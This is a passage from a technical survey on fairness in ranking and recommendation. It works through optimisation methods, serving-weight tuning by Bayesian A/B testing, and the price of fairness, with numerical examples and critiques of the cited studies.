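### Turning the matrix back into rankings

The platform can't show anyone a matrix, and it can't fill the positions independently, because the same item might come up twice. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition solves this by writing the matrix as a weighted average of complete rankings. It repeats three steps:

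1. Find a ranking that uses only non-zero entries.
2. Give it a probability equal to the smallest of those entries.
3. Subtract that probability from each of them.

In the example, the ranking b, a, c uses the entries 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, so it gets a probability of 0.4, the smallest entry. Subtracting 0.4 from each of these entries leaves a with 0.6 at position 1, and b and c with 0.3 each at both positions 2 and 3. The rankings a, b, c and a, c, b then get a probability of 0.3 each. If the platform draws one of the three rankings with these probabilities for each viewing, the items get exactly the exposures in the table.

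The procedure can continue as long as the row and column totals are positive, because each subtraction lowers them all by the same amount, and another suitable ranking exists whenever they are equal and positive. Each subtraction also turns at least one entry into zero, so the procedure must end. It needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings.

The same matrix can come from different sets of rankings, and users may notice the difference. Suppose a service has two comedies and two dramas. It could show both comedies first half the time and both dramas first the other half. It could instead put one comedy and one drama in the top two places every time, without changing how often any film appears at each position. Wang and Joachims look for decompositions like the second, where each ranking is varied. Finding the most varied ranking at each step is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for all cases.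 They therefore start from the ranking with the highest utility and swap pairs of items as long as this increases variety.

The main weakness is speed. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022), in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, put the total work at around n⁵ operations for n items, so doubling the number of items multiplies the work by about 32. On their laptop, the decomposition alone took about 70 seconds for 100 items. Wang and Joachims tested their version on sets of 15 films.

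### Repeated sorting with the Frank–Wolfe method

Personalised lists need a separate matrix of probabilities for each user. Do and colleagues tested their method on data from the music site Last.fm, where the matrices for 1,900 users and 2,500 artists would contain about 12 billion probabilities. They avoid storing them all by using the Frank–Wolfe method, a general procedure for maximising a concave function.

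The method replaces the welfare function with a linear approximation at the current solution, finds the best solution to this simpler problem, and moves part of the way towards it. For rankings, the simpler problem separates into one problem per user, and the answer to each is a sort. The platform calculates an adjusted score for every user i and item j:

score(i, j) = f′(uᵢ) × relevance(i, j) + h′(vⱼ)

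Here uᵢ is the user's current utility, vⱼ is the item's current exposure, and f′ and h′ are the slopes of the welfare functions for users and producers, which are steeper for those who have less. Suppose both functions are logarithms with equal weight, and a user has a utility of 2. An item with relevance 0.9 and an exposure of 1,000 scores 0.9/2 + 1/1,000 = 0.451. An item with relevance 0.8 and an exposure of 10 scores 0.8/2 + 1/10 = 0.5, so it is ranked first.

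Sorting every user's items by these scores gives a new set of lists, Sₜ. The method then averages it with the previous solution:

Pₜ = (1 − γₜ) Pₜ₋₁ + γₜ Sₜ, where γₜ = 2/(t + 2)

The earlier example with items x and y shows how this converges. The objective is 0.8 log(u_A) + 0.2 log(u_B), everyone sees the same item, and the platform starts by always showing x. An item's score is its relevance to A times 0.8/u_A, plus its relevance to B times 0.2/u_B.

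| Round | Score of x | Score of y | Item added | Its weight | New share of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.16 | y | 2/3 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.96 | x | 1/2 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.98 | x | 2/5 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.02 | y | 1/3 | 53% |

The share continues to move up and down in smaller steps and settles at 73%, the best mixture for this objective.

Each round takes about |I| × ln K operations per user, where |I| is the number of items and K is the number of places in the list. The platform stores only K more item numbers per user. The solution is already a weighted average of complete rankings, so it needs no separate decomposition. Do and colleagues prove that the maximum distance from the best possible welfare shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, so running ten times as many rounds reduces that maximum to a tenth.

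The guarantee is weaker when the welfare function curves sharply, as the logarithm does near zero. This is another reason to add a small constant to every utility before taking logarithms. Even with a constant of 0.01, the curvature can reach 10,000, and the theoretical error bound grows in proportion to the curvature.

The method also works for groups of users or items and for concave penalised objectives. Do and colleagues used it to optimise both welfare functions and penalised objectives on Last.fm, treating estimated preferences as the true ones. When they measured inequality of exposure by the Gini index, the welfare functions gave users more total utility at every Gini value up to about 0.5. When they used the standard deviation instead, penalising the standard deviation worked best. Each objective did well on the measure closest to what it optimised, so having an efficient solver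 isn't enough to decide which objective is better.

### The set of achievable exposures

When many people make the same search and the platform treats them alike, even the matrix contains more detail than necessary. Total welfare depends only on each item's relevance and exposure, so n exposure values, one per item, are enough. Kletti and colleagues work directly with these values and call the set of all combinations a platform can achieve the expohedron.

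Each corner of the set of achievable exposures comes from always showing the same ranking, and every other point is a mixture of corners. Three items have six possible orders, so with attention weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 the set is a flat hexagon. A point belongs to the set exactly when its exposures have the same total as the attention weights and, for every k, its k smallest exposures add up to at least the sum of the k smallest weights. Exposures of 1.1, 0.4 and 0 fail because the two smallest add up to 0.4, which is less than 0.5.

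Kletti and colleagues measure unfairness as the distance between the actual exposures and a target that the platform chooses. In the example, a target proportional to relevance gives a, b and c exposures of 0.75, 0.667 and 0.083. The method starts at this target and moves in the direction that raises total welfare fastest. When it reaches the edge of the hexagon, it follows the edge to the ranking with the highest welfare.

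| Point on the curve | Exposure of a | Exposure of b | Exposure of c | Total welfare | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 1.217 | 0 |
| Edge of the hexagon | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0 | 1.280 | 0.103 |
| Sorted by relevance | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.300 | 0.312 |

These points and the straight segments between them make up the whole trade-off curve. The segments are straight because points with equal unfairness lie on circles around the target, while points with equal welfare lie on parallel lines. The least unfair point on each line is where a circle just touches it, and these points all lie in the same direction from the target. The curve also shows where to stop, since the first segment adds 0.063 to total welfare for a distance of 0.103, while the second adds only 0.020 for a further 0.209.

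The method turns a point into rankings by drawing a line from a corner through the point to the opposite boundary. For the target, the line from the ranking a, b, c reaches the boundary at exposures of 0.25, 1 and 0.25. The target is a third of the way along this line, so a, b, c gets a probability of 2/3. The boundary point is halfway between the rankings b, a, c and b, c, a, so each gets 1/6. With more items, the method repeats this on smaller and smaller faces.

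For n items, the method needs at most n rankings. With 100 items, that is at most 100 rankings, compared with up to 9,802 for the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition. Tracing the trade-off curve takes about n² log n operations, as does decomposing one point on it into rankings.

Having fewer rankings also makes it easier to show them in the right proportions. Kletti and colleagues note that ten coin tosses produce exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Random draws can likewise miss a target over a short period, so they use a fixed schedule instead. In the example, the platform could repeat the sequence abc, abc, bac, abc, abc, bca, which has the right proportions after every six viewings. In their tests, such schedules approached the target faster than random draws.

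In tests on two collections of search data, limited to queries with fewer than 100 items, the method produced the same trade-offs as quadratic programming, an exact method that works with the full matrix, and took less time. A simple controller, which gives a bonus to any item that has fallen behind its target and then sorts again, came very close to the best curve. It was faster for 1,000 rankings, but its running time grows with every ranking, so it was slower over longer periods. It is not guaranteed to reach the best curve in other settings.

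The method requires an achievable target that never gives a more relevant item less exposure than a less relevant one. It handles one query at a time and covers fairness between individual items, not between groups of users. If everyone gets the same randomised ranking, each user group's utility is also a weighted sum of the n exposures, so a convex program for user groups could work with n unknowns instead of n². However, it would not have the simple path of straight lines from a target.

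### Extending the method to groups of items

*Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai and Hoang, 2024) adapts the expohedron to groups of items. Moving exposure between two items in the same group now leaves unfairness unchanged, so many points are equally fair. The path of best trade-offs still consists of straight segments, but it can cross many faces of the expohedron, and the number can't be known in advance. The exact method's running time rose rapidly even in the range of 8 to 20 items, and Mai and Hoang recommend it only for checking the theory.

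A faster method relies on all corners of the expohedron lying on a sphere. It finds the fairest end and the most useful end of the curve of best trade-offs, connects them by the shortest path on the sphere, and projects this path back onto the expohedron. The result is approximate, so the method corrects it at selected points by solving a small quadratic program. Correcting more points brings the result closer to the true curve but takes longer.

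With seven correction points, the method took about 38% as long as full quadratic programming on one search dataset and 22% as long on the other. The decomposition from Kletti and colleagues gave a larger speedup, running about 30 to 55 times as fast as the Birkhoff–von Neumann procedure. These figures again come from queries with at most 100 documents.

Kletti and colleagues found the simple controller nearly optimal, but in Mai and Hoang's tests it produced only one trade-off per dataset, whatever the size of the bonus, and on one dataset that trade-off was very unfair. The difference may come from the longer lists, the many tied relevance scores in the data, or the changes Mai and Hoang made to the controller to handle groups. A platform that uses such a controller should compare it with an exact solution on a sample of queries.

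### Training a model instead of rearranging its results

Solving an optimisation problem for each search adds delay. In *Querywise Fair Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization*, a study at Amazon, Mahapatra, Dong and Momma (2023) consider this impractical for large search platforms. They instead train the scoring model to make the trade-off, so the live system only has to calculate scores and sort.

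Training requires randomised rankings because an item's position in a sorted list jumps when scores change, while the probabilities of different rankings change smoothly. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce distribution, which draws the first item with probability proportional to e raised to its score, removes that item, and repeats the draw with the remaining items. Mahapatra and colleagues get the same distribution more quickly by adding random Gumbel noise to every score and sorting once.

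This approach doesn't guarantee a global optimum, because utility and disparity are linear in the probabilities of rankings but not in the scores or the model's parameters. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian proved that, for some sets of items, no scoring rule can achieve the best solution.

Training usually follows the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. With two losses, one for poor relevance and one for disparity, there are two gradients, g₁ and g₂. Multiple-gradient descent looks for a step that reduces both. It chooses α between 0 and 1 to minimise the length of the combined gradient:

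|αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂|²

If the two losses have gradients g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the shortest combination αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ is (0.3, 0.9), at α = 0.1. A small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses at the same rate. When the shortest combination has length zero, no small step improves both losses, and training stops. *Multi-FR* trains recommenders this way, then uses a separate rule to choose among several solutions.

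The method may not stop at the trade-off the platform wants. Suppose the only parameter is p, the share of viewings in which the platform shows x rather than y. Raising p always improves welfare and worsens the gap, so no step improves both. The method therefore stops wherever it starts, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. If the problem isn't convex, the method can also stop even when a distant solution is better on both objectives.

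Mahapatra and colleagues gain more control with the Tchebycheff function, which scores a model by its larger weighted loss:

minimise the larger of λF and 1 − U

Here U is average relevance, measured by NDCG, and F is the average disparity in exposure. Each training step reduces whichever term is currently larger. If some model has a disparity of at most 1/λ, the best model for this objective does too. Both terms are at most 1 for the first model, so the larger term can't exceed 1 for the best one. With λ = 10, for example, the best model has a disparity of at most 0.1 if any model does. This applies to the true optimum, which training may not reach.

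### Amazon's query-by-query method

Gaps that favour opposite groups in different queries can cancel out when averaged, as they can across viewings of a randomised ranking. Mahapatra and colleagues prevent cancellation across queries by taking the absolute value of each query's gap before averaging. They also apply the Tchebycheff function to each query separately, so a single training step can improve relevance for one query and reduce disparity for another.

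One approach adapts Exact Pareto Optimal (EPO) search, which combines the gradients of the two losses to steer them towards a chosen ratio, then reduces both losses once they are close to it. The original version solves a small optimisation problem at every step, which would take too long to do for each of several hundred thousand queries. The adapted version replaces this with a matrix calculation that a computer can carry out for many queries in parallel.

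The tests used three datasets, and in each one the aim was to give two groups of items the same average exposure:

- German Credit had 500 training queries of 20 loan applicants each, grouped by the purpose of the loan.
- Microsoft's web search data had about 18,900 training queries with up to 1,251 pages each, grouped by page length.
- Data from an online shop had about 735,000 training queries with up to 309 products each, grouped by price.

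Mahapatra and colleagues trained models with a range of fairness weights. For each limit on disparity, they reported the model with the most relevant rankings among those that met the limit on 95% or 99% of test queries. Under strict limits, the Tchebycheff methods that averaged over queries clearly beat the ordinary weighted sum on the credit and shopping data. Under looser limits, the weighted sum beat them. The query-by-query methods did worse than the averaged ones under strict limits, probably because a single model can't achieve the same ratio of losses on every query, but they did well under looser limits.

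Moderate attention to fairness also improved relevance. The table shows the best average NDCG that each method reached:

| Training method | German Credit | Microsoft search | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.598 | 0.639 | 0.920 |
| Weighted sum | 0.604 | 0.695 | 0.928 |
| Tchebycheff, averaged over queries | 0.605 | 0.639 | 0.920 |
| Tchebycheff, query by query | 0.601 | 0.697 | 0.920 |
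| EPO, query by query | 0.611 | 0.655 | 0.938 |

Mahapatra and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning two tasks together. The fairness task limits which models fit the training data, which can help the chosen model work better on new queries. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The largest gain is on the Microsoft data, where the model trained only for relevance barely improved during training and so was easy to beat. The ordinary weighted sum gained nearly as much there. The study also appears to have chosen the best fairness weight using the test data, which favours methods with many settings over a baseline with one.

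The gain on the shopping data, from 0.920 to 0.938, is harder to dismiss because the dataset is large and the baseline was already good. Even there, only one of the two query-by-query methods improved relevance. The result shows that a fairness objective doesn't always reduce relevance, but not that platforms should generally expect a gain. The study also provides no direct evidence about user groups, because all its groups consisted of the items in the rankings.

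### Small batches and the worst-off group

Large models usually learn from small batches of data. This works well when the objective is an average over users, because the average of a random batch is correct on average. The max-min rule lacks this property because it depends on the lowest group average.

Suppose each user's utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so two groups both have a true average utility of 0.5. If a batch contains one user from each group, the lower of the two values is 1 only a quarter of the time, so the batch estimate of the lower group average is 0.25 on average. With four users from each group it averages 0.36, and with 100 it averages 0.47. The shortfall from 0.5 is a Jensen gap, named after the inequality that says a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. The gap grows with the number of groups, and with ten groups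 and one user from each, the batch estimate averages only 0.001.

The bias also affects which group the model learns to help. Suppose group A has a true average of 0.6 and group B has 0.5. With four users from each group, A looks worse than B in about 26% of batches, and the two are tied in another 26%. A training step that helps whichever group looks worse therefore often helps the wrong one. A small group can also be missing from a batch altogether, which happens in about 37% of random batches of 100 for a group with 1% of users.

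Larger batches reduce the problem but need more memory. Another solution uses the fact that the lowest group average equals the smallest weighted average that any set of group weights can produce:

lowest u_g = minimum over w of Σ w_g u_g, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1

For fixed group weights, the weighted sum of group utilities is an average over users. If each user's utility is multiplied by w_g/s_g, where w_g is the group's weight and s_g is its population share, even a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of that sum. Training can then alternate between improving the model with the current weights and shifting weight towards groups that have done badly over many batches. Batch estimates of other concave functions of group utility, including the logarithm, are also biased, although usually less than estimates of the minimum.

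### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the quality of their solutions and the size of problem they can handle:

| Method | Guarantee | Scale in the tests | Groups it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex program and Birkhoff–von Neumann | Global optimum | 15 films at a time | Users and items |
| Frank–Wolfe | Approaches the global optimum | 13,000 users | Users and items |
| Expohedron, Kletti and colleagues | Exact trade-off curve | Under 100 items per query | Individual items |
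| Sphere approximation, Mai and Hoang | Approaches the curve with more correction points | Up to 100 items per query | Items |
| Gradient training, Mahapatra and colleagues | None for the trained model | 735,000 queries | Items |

For gaps between user groups, the convex program is the natural choice when a platform shows everyone the same short list, and Frank–Wolfe is better suited to personalised lists. Both need a concave objective. Frank–Wolfe also has to optimise for all users together when producers' exposure matters, so the platform must update its solution as people and items come and go. Gradient training avoids this work at search time, and its disparity term could in principle measure a gap between user groups instead of item groups. The training data would then need to include each user's group, which many platforms do not know.

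## How can a live platform be tuned when outcomes are known only from experiments?

The methods in the previous section start from a prediction of how relevant each item is to each person. A large platform has many such predictions, but the benefit people get depends on several programs that engineers build and adjust separately. Often only an A/B test can reliably show how a new setting changes that benefit. The test gives the new setting to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one. Hsu and colleagues, most of whom work at LinkedIn, propose a way to choose settings when A/B tests are used to measure both total welfare and the gap between groups.

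### Retrieval, predictions and serving weights

A platform with millions of items can't run its best models on all of them at every visit, so it works in stages:

1. A fast retrieval program selects a manageable number of candidates, often thousands.
2. Several slower models predict, for each candidate, the probability that the user will click, apply, share and so on.
3. The platform multiplies each probability by a serving weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total.

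LinkedIn's feed, for example, ranks items by a weighted sum of predicted actions, including job applications, as described in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018). The formula fixes one weight at 1 because only the ratios between the weights affect the order.

Engineers can't set these weights with the gradient methods they use to train the models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgenticRecTune* that sorting the items and cutting off the list make the outcome jump as the weights change. They add that changing any of the models makes the old weights outdated, so Google's Discover feed, which they work on, needs regular retuning.

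### Why one set of weights follows the majority

Suppose a job site shows each user one of two vacancies. Group A is 80% of users and group B is 20%. Members of A use the site mainly to browse, so a click is worth 1 to them and an application 0.5. Members of B need a job soon, so a click is worth 0.2 and an application 1.5. The predicted probabilities are the same for both groups and exactly right.

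| Vacancy | P(click) | P(application) | Utility to A | Utility to B | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.462 |

With one set of weights for everyone, W is highest when each weight equals the outcome's average value across the population. For clicks this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and for applications it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.70, so an application counts 0.83 times as much as a click. The best ratio would be 0.5 for members of A and 7.5 for members of B, so the ratio that maximizes W is much closer to A's than to B's.

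Vacancy 2 comes first only if the ratio is above 1.5. The site therefore shows everyone vacancy 1, and the gap is 0.38. An engineer who tunes the weights by experiment gets the same result without knowing anything about the groups, because the average in each test counts A four times as much as B.

Hsu and colleagues keep one global set of weights, partly for legal reasons, though the site could use different weights for the two groups. Their method requires data on people's groups only to measure results, not to rank items.

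### Three sources of a gap

In the model that Hsu and colleagues use, each session ends with one recommended item, and utility comes from what the user does with it. If Yₖ is 1 when outcome k happens and 0 otherwise, and aₖ is the value of that outcome, then:

u_g = average of Σ aₖYₖ over the sessions of group g

It helps to compare this figure with the best item in the catalogue for each group. Retrieval loss is the value a group loses because the retrieval program misses that item. Ranking loss is the further value it loses because the platform doesn't show the best of the retrieved candidates. The gap is then the sum of three terms:

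- the difference between the groups' best items (A's minus B's)
- the difference in retrieval loss (B's minus A's)
- the difference in ranking loss (B's minus A's)

In the example with two vacancies, the best item is worth 0.65 to A and 0.51 to B, which accounts for 0.14 of the gap. Retrieval loses nothing. The other 0.24 is B's ranking loss. Because the predictions are perfect, this loss comes entirely from the shared weights.

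Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives an upper bound on the gap when the prediction models are equally accurate for both groups. The bound stays above zero if the groups want different things. An upper bound can't prove that a gap exists, since the true gap could be much smaller, but the vacancies show that a gap can exist even when the models are equally accurate.

Theorem 3.3 concerns retrieval, and the definition behind it counts all outcomes equally, so suppose now that a click and an application are each worth 1 to everyone. The catalogue has one item for each group that is worth 0.9 to that group. Retrieval finds A's item, which has a click probability of 0.5 and an application probability of 0.4. It misses B's item, and the best candidate it finds for B has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Even a perfect ranker then gives A 0.9 and B only 0.5, and no choice of serving weights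 can raise B's value further. The only way to close the gap at this stage is to level down by showing A something worse.

The proof is less secure than the conclusion. It subtracts an upper bound on one group's utility from an upper bound on the other's, but the difference between two upper bounds doesn't limit the difference between the actual values. In the example, the bounds differ by 0.4, but the actual gap is zero if the ranker shows A an item worth 0.5. Retrieval does set the maximum utility B can get.

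The same weakness can also hurt producers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that a first stage can leave out so many relevant items from small businesses that no later stage can make the result fair. It proposes a score threshold for retrieval that provably lets through enough relevant items from each group while keeping the number of candidates as small as possible. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) notes that platforms use two-stage systems widely, but there is little research on them compared with single-stage ones.

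*Practical Compositional Fairness* reports more optimistic results. Fair components don't always add up to a fair system, but they largely did on several datasets, including one from a large working recommender. The paper measures the exposure of items and how accurately the system orders pairs of them. Neither measure depends on whether groups of users want different things, so the results are encouraging for producers but don't apply to the job site's problem.

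### Modelling results that are expensive to measure

If the serving weights can't be calculated, the platform has to try out different values. *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2018) reports that each test at Facebook can take a week or longer. With four weights and ten possible values for each, testing every combination would take 10,000 tests. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer because it uses the results so far to choose what to test next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for problems with fewer than about 20 settings and at most a few hundred evaluations.

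The method needs a model of the unknown function that links the weights to the outcome, usually a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process models the outcomes at any collection of settings with a joint normal distribution. Outcomes are highly correlated at similar settings, and the correlation falls towards zero as the settings become more different, so a test at one setting also provides information about similar ones.

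Suppose that before any tests the engineers expect W to be about 0.50 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The first test gives 0.60, and for simplicity it has no measurement error. For another setting whose outcome has correlation ρ with the tested one, the model now predicts:

- mean = 0.50 + ρ × (0.60 − 0.50)
- standard deviation = 0.10 × √(1 − ρ²)

The prediction is close to 0.60 and fairly certain near the tested setting. Far from that setting, it returns to 0.50 and is almost as uncertain as before the test.

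Next, the method has to choose where to test. The standard rule is expected improvement, which Frazier derives from a thought experiment. If only one test remains and the platform will then keep the best setting it has seen, a test is worth the amount by which its result exceeds the current best, or nothing if it falls short. Expected improvement is the average of this amount over all the results that the model considers possible. Let Δ be the predicted mean minus the current best and σ the standard deviation. Then:

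expected improvement = Δ × Φ(Δ/σ) + σ × φ(Δ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. For three candidate settings, the calculation gives:

| Correlation with the tested setting | Predicted W | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.595 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.65 | 0.565 | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.510 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

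The closest setting has the highest prediction, but its result will probably be close to 0.60. The most distant one could be much better, though it will probably be worse. The setting in between is the best one to test. After the test, the engineers update the model and recalculate expected improvement.

Real tests have measurement error, so nobody knows for certain which setting is currently best. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, handle this by simulating many sets of true past results that fit the data and averaging the expected improvement over them. They tested the method on a Facebook ranking system, using six settings of the program that gathers content for the prediction models, so it can tune retrieval as well as serving weights.

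### Searching for two goals at once

A simple way to include the gap is to cap DER, the disparity measure based on each group's share of the summed averages. Constrained expected improvement multiplies a setting's expected improvement in W by its probability of meeting the cap. A setting with an expected improvement of 0.016 and a 30% chance of meeting the cap scores 0.0048. Another with an expected improvement of 0.010 and an 80% chance scores 0.0080, so the platform tests that one first. This multiplication treats a setting's W and DER as independent.

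Hsu and colleagues considered capping the utility gap between groups but rejected the idea. The drawback here is that the designer has to set the cap before anyone knows which gaps are achievable or how much welfare would be lost in reaching them. A cap that is too strict may rule out every setting, and a loose one provides no incentive to narrow the gap further once it is met.

They use expected hypervolume improvement instead, which searches for the whole trade-off curve. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) gives the general definition. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area on a graph with W on the horizontal axis and 1 − DER on the vertical axis, so that higher values are better on both. Each policy is a point on the graph, and it is the upper right corner of a rectangle whose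 lower left corner is a fixed reference point. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

With items x and y from the earlier example and a reference point at zero on both axes, the rectangle for x is 0.84 wide and 0.556 high. The one for y is 0.68 wide and 0.994 high. Together they cover 0.765, in the shape of two steps. A policy that shows x half the time and y half the time has a W of 0.76 and a 1 − DER of 0.870. Its rectangle fills part of the corner between the steps:

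(0.76 − 0.68) × (0.870 − 0.556) = 0.025

This is the hypervolume improvement. A policy that is worse than y on both objectives would lie inside y's rectangle and add no area. Before the test, the model gives only a probability for each result, so the method averages the added area over the possible results, weighted by those probabilities. If the mixture were equally likely to perform as above or to fall inside y's rectangle, its expected improvement would be about 0.013.

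Changing the units of either axis and converting the reference point to match multiplies every added area by the same factor, so the order of the candidates stays the same. The designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate during the search, but still has to choose a point on the curve at the end.

The reference point affects which items count as improvements. Item z, which gives both groups 0.3, adds an area of 0.30 × 0.006, or about 0.002, because its DER is slightly lower than y's. Finding z would therefore count as a small improvement even though both groups prefer y. If the designer moves the reference point to a W of 0.5, z adds nothing. Moving it prevents the search from rewarding very low total welfare, but it doesn't protect any one group.

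Daulton and colleagues note that the expected area has a simple formula only when the objectives are independent and the method tests one setting at a time. Otherwise, the method has to estimate it by simulating possible results. W and DER are rarely independent because they come from the same group utilities. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) extends the approach to noisy measurements.

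### How well the search worked

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic and real datasets. Group A made up 80% of users and group B 20%, and retrieval supplied 20 items at a time. They simulated the differences between the groups' preferences. In each round, the method generated ten promising settings and tested the one with the best expected score for equality. They ran 20 trials of 20 rounds each and compared the method with random search and a Bayesian search based only on utility.

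The paper defines its equality score, DER, inconsistently. The printed formula gives 1 when the groups are equal, but the sentence below it gives 0, as in the original measure by Friedberg and colleagues. The formula matches the experiments, in which higher scores are better.

The new method achieved more equal results than both alternatives on all four datasets. Its utility was slightly lower on the Electronics dataset, but utility there barely changed with the weights, so no method could raise or lower it much.

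Random search is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because twenty random settings have an 88% chance of including at least one from the best tenth. Doing better within 20 rounds is therefore a real achievement. It is less surprising that the method beat the utility-only search on equality, because that search optimised only utility. Always choosing the candidate with the best expected equality also biases the search towards equality. A comparison with a penalised objective, or with constrained expected improvement at several caps, would have shown more clearly how much the hypervolume calculation contributes.

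The tests also simplify the problem, and none took place on a live service. The method works well when groups' preferences differ in the way the researchers simulated, but real differences may be smaller or harder to express through a few weights. The model treats sessions as independent, although people who get poor recommendations may stop visiting, and their clicks or lack of clicks become training data for the next model. Each session has only one recommended item, so the tests don't measure how attention declines down a list.

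### Measuring the gap is harder than measuring the average

On a live service, noise affects DER much more than W. Suppose 40,000 users try a setting, and 10% of group A click compared with 8% of group B. If each click counts as one unit of utility, W is 0.096 with a standard error of about 0.0015, or 1.5% of its value. DER is 0.012 with a standard error of 0.0046, or 37% of its value, according to the variance formula from Friedberg and colleagues.

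Most of this uncertainty comes from group B, which makes up a fifth of the users in the test but contributes 84% of the variance. If another setting halved the difference in click rates by raising group B's rate to 9%, DER would fall by 0.0096. With 40,000 users on each setting, that drop is just under two standard errors, so a test of this size could easily miss it. A hundred times as many users would make the standard errors a tenth as large.

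Friedberg and colleagues also checked the formula against estimates from resampling the data of past LinkedIn experiments. For experiments with 40,000 members, which they consider relatively small, the two differed by a factor of up to 2.5, but the difference shrank in larger experiments. At exact parity, the formula gives a variance of zero even though the measured DER still varies, so a search that relied on it would underestimate the uncertainty for the settings that look most equal.

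Experiments also take time. Twenty one-week rounds would take almost five months, and by then the platform would probably have changed some of its models, making the early results out of date. Running tests in parallel shortens the process, and Facebook often tests up to 50 configurations at once, according to Letham and colleagues. But this divides the available users among more tests, which makes the gap harder to measure in each one.

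### Newer ways of tuning

Some platforms now avoid running a new experiment for every setting. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that estimates the effect of different weights from existing data. It searches a grid for weights that keep every important metric above its minimum, then picks the set with the smallest overall size. The search can be repeated daily to keep up with changes in the models and in people's behaviour. This is faster than running new experiments, but it relies on the estimator, which is particularly risky for small groups with little data.

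Others let AI agents run the experiments. In Google's system, one agent based on the Gemini language model proposes new settings with reasons, and a second removes weak proposals. A third runs live tests of the rest and collects the results, which other agents summarise for the next round. Wu and colleagues report that this has led to several launches on Discover. The goal is to raise the main metrics, such as daily users and engagement, while keeping secondary ones above a minimum. A minimum for 1 − DER, or for each group's utility, could be added without new mathematics. Without such a minimum, faster tuning will move the weights towards the majority's tastes sooner.

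In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), agents also rewrite the definition of success that the ranking model learns from, for example by combining clicks with a measure of satisfaction. A platform that allows this should measure the utility gap between groups with a definition of utility that the agents can't change, or it won't be able to compare results over time.

Automatic searches tend to change many settings at once, including ones that hardly matter for the goal. *BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the settings that a Bayesian search recommends and returns them to their current values one at a time, stopping when another reset would lose too much of the expected benefit. Choosing candidates this way took about 1.5 times as long as in an ordinary search, compared with 7 to 34 times for earlier methods with the same aim. Making fewer changes leaves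 less to check for side effects, such as harm to a group left out of the objective. But a setting that hardly affects the average can still matter to a small group, so a platform concerned about gaps between groups should include them in the objective before resetting anything.

Tests at Pinterest show that improving one outcome can worsen others. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes an AI agent that directly edits a retrieval model's weights. In live tests with about 10 million users per test group, six versions all increased how often people opened a post to look more closely, but some reduced how often they saved posts. When the researchers changed the goal to favour saves, long clicks fell. If one group of users mainly saves posts and another mainly clicks through to other sites, each version would benefit one group more than the other, even though no setting refers to groups.

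A platform can also adjust retrieval. *PinRec* (2025), another Pinterest system, takes the desired mix of outcomes as an input when it selects candidates. In one live experiment, the researchers fixed a fifth of this mix and divided the rest between saves and clicks in five different ways, which let them trace the trade-off between the two. A platform could use such a control to look for candidates that a minority values. Serving weights can't bring these candidates back once retrieval has left them out.

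A more direct way to handle differing tastes is to drop the single set of weights. *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation to find separate weights for each group of users. On the job site, this would show vacancy 1 to A and vacancy 2 to B, raising W from 0.574 to 0.622 and reducing the gap from 0.38 to 0.14 without making anyone worse off. *Pantheon* (2025) learns how to combine the predictions for each individual user of a live-streaming service. Compared with the earlier fixed formula, it increased the number of users who clicked by between 0.5% and 1.7% in four parts of the service. Weights based on each person's behaviour could help a minority without using anyone's group membership, but only if that behaviour reveals what its members want. A higher total alone can't show whether the minority's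 members benefited.

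## How much total benefit does a smaller gap cost?

The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total benefit that a platform gives up to meet a fairness goal:

price of fairness = (highest possible W − W of the fairer policy) / highest possible W

In the example with items x, y and z, the highest possible W is 0.84, which the platform gets by always showing x.

| Policy | W | Gap | Price of fairness |
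|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 0.840 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 73% x, 27% y (Nash welfare) | 0.797 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Half x, half y | 0.760 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 29% x, 71% y (cap of 0.3) | 0.726 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Always y | 0.680 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Always z | 0.300 | 0 | 64% |

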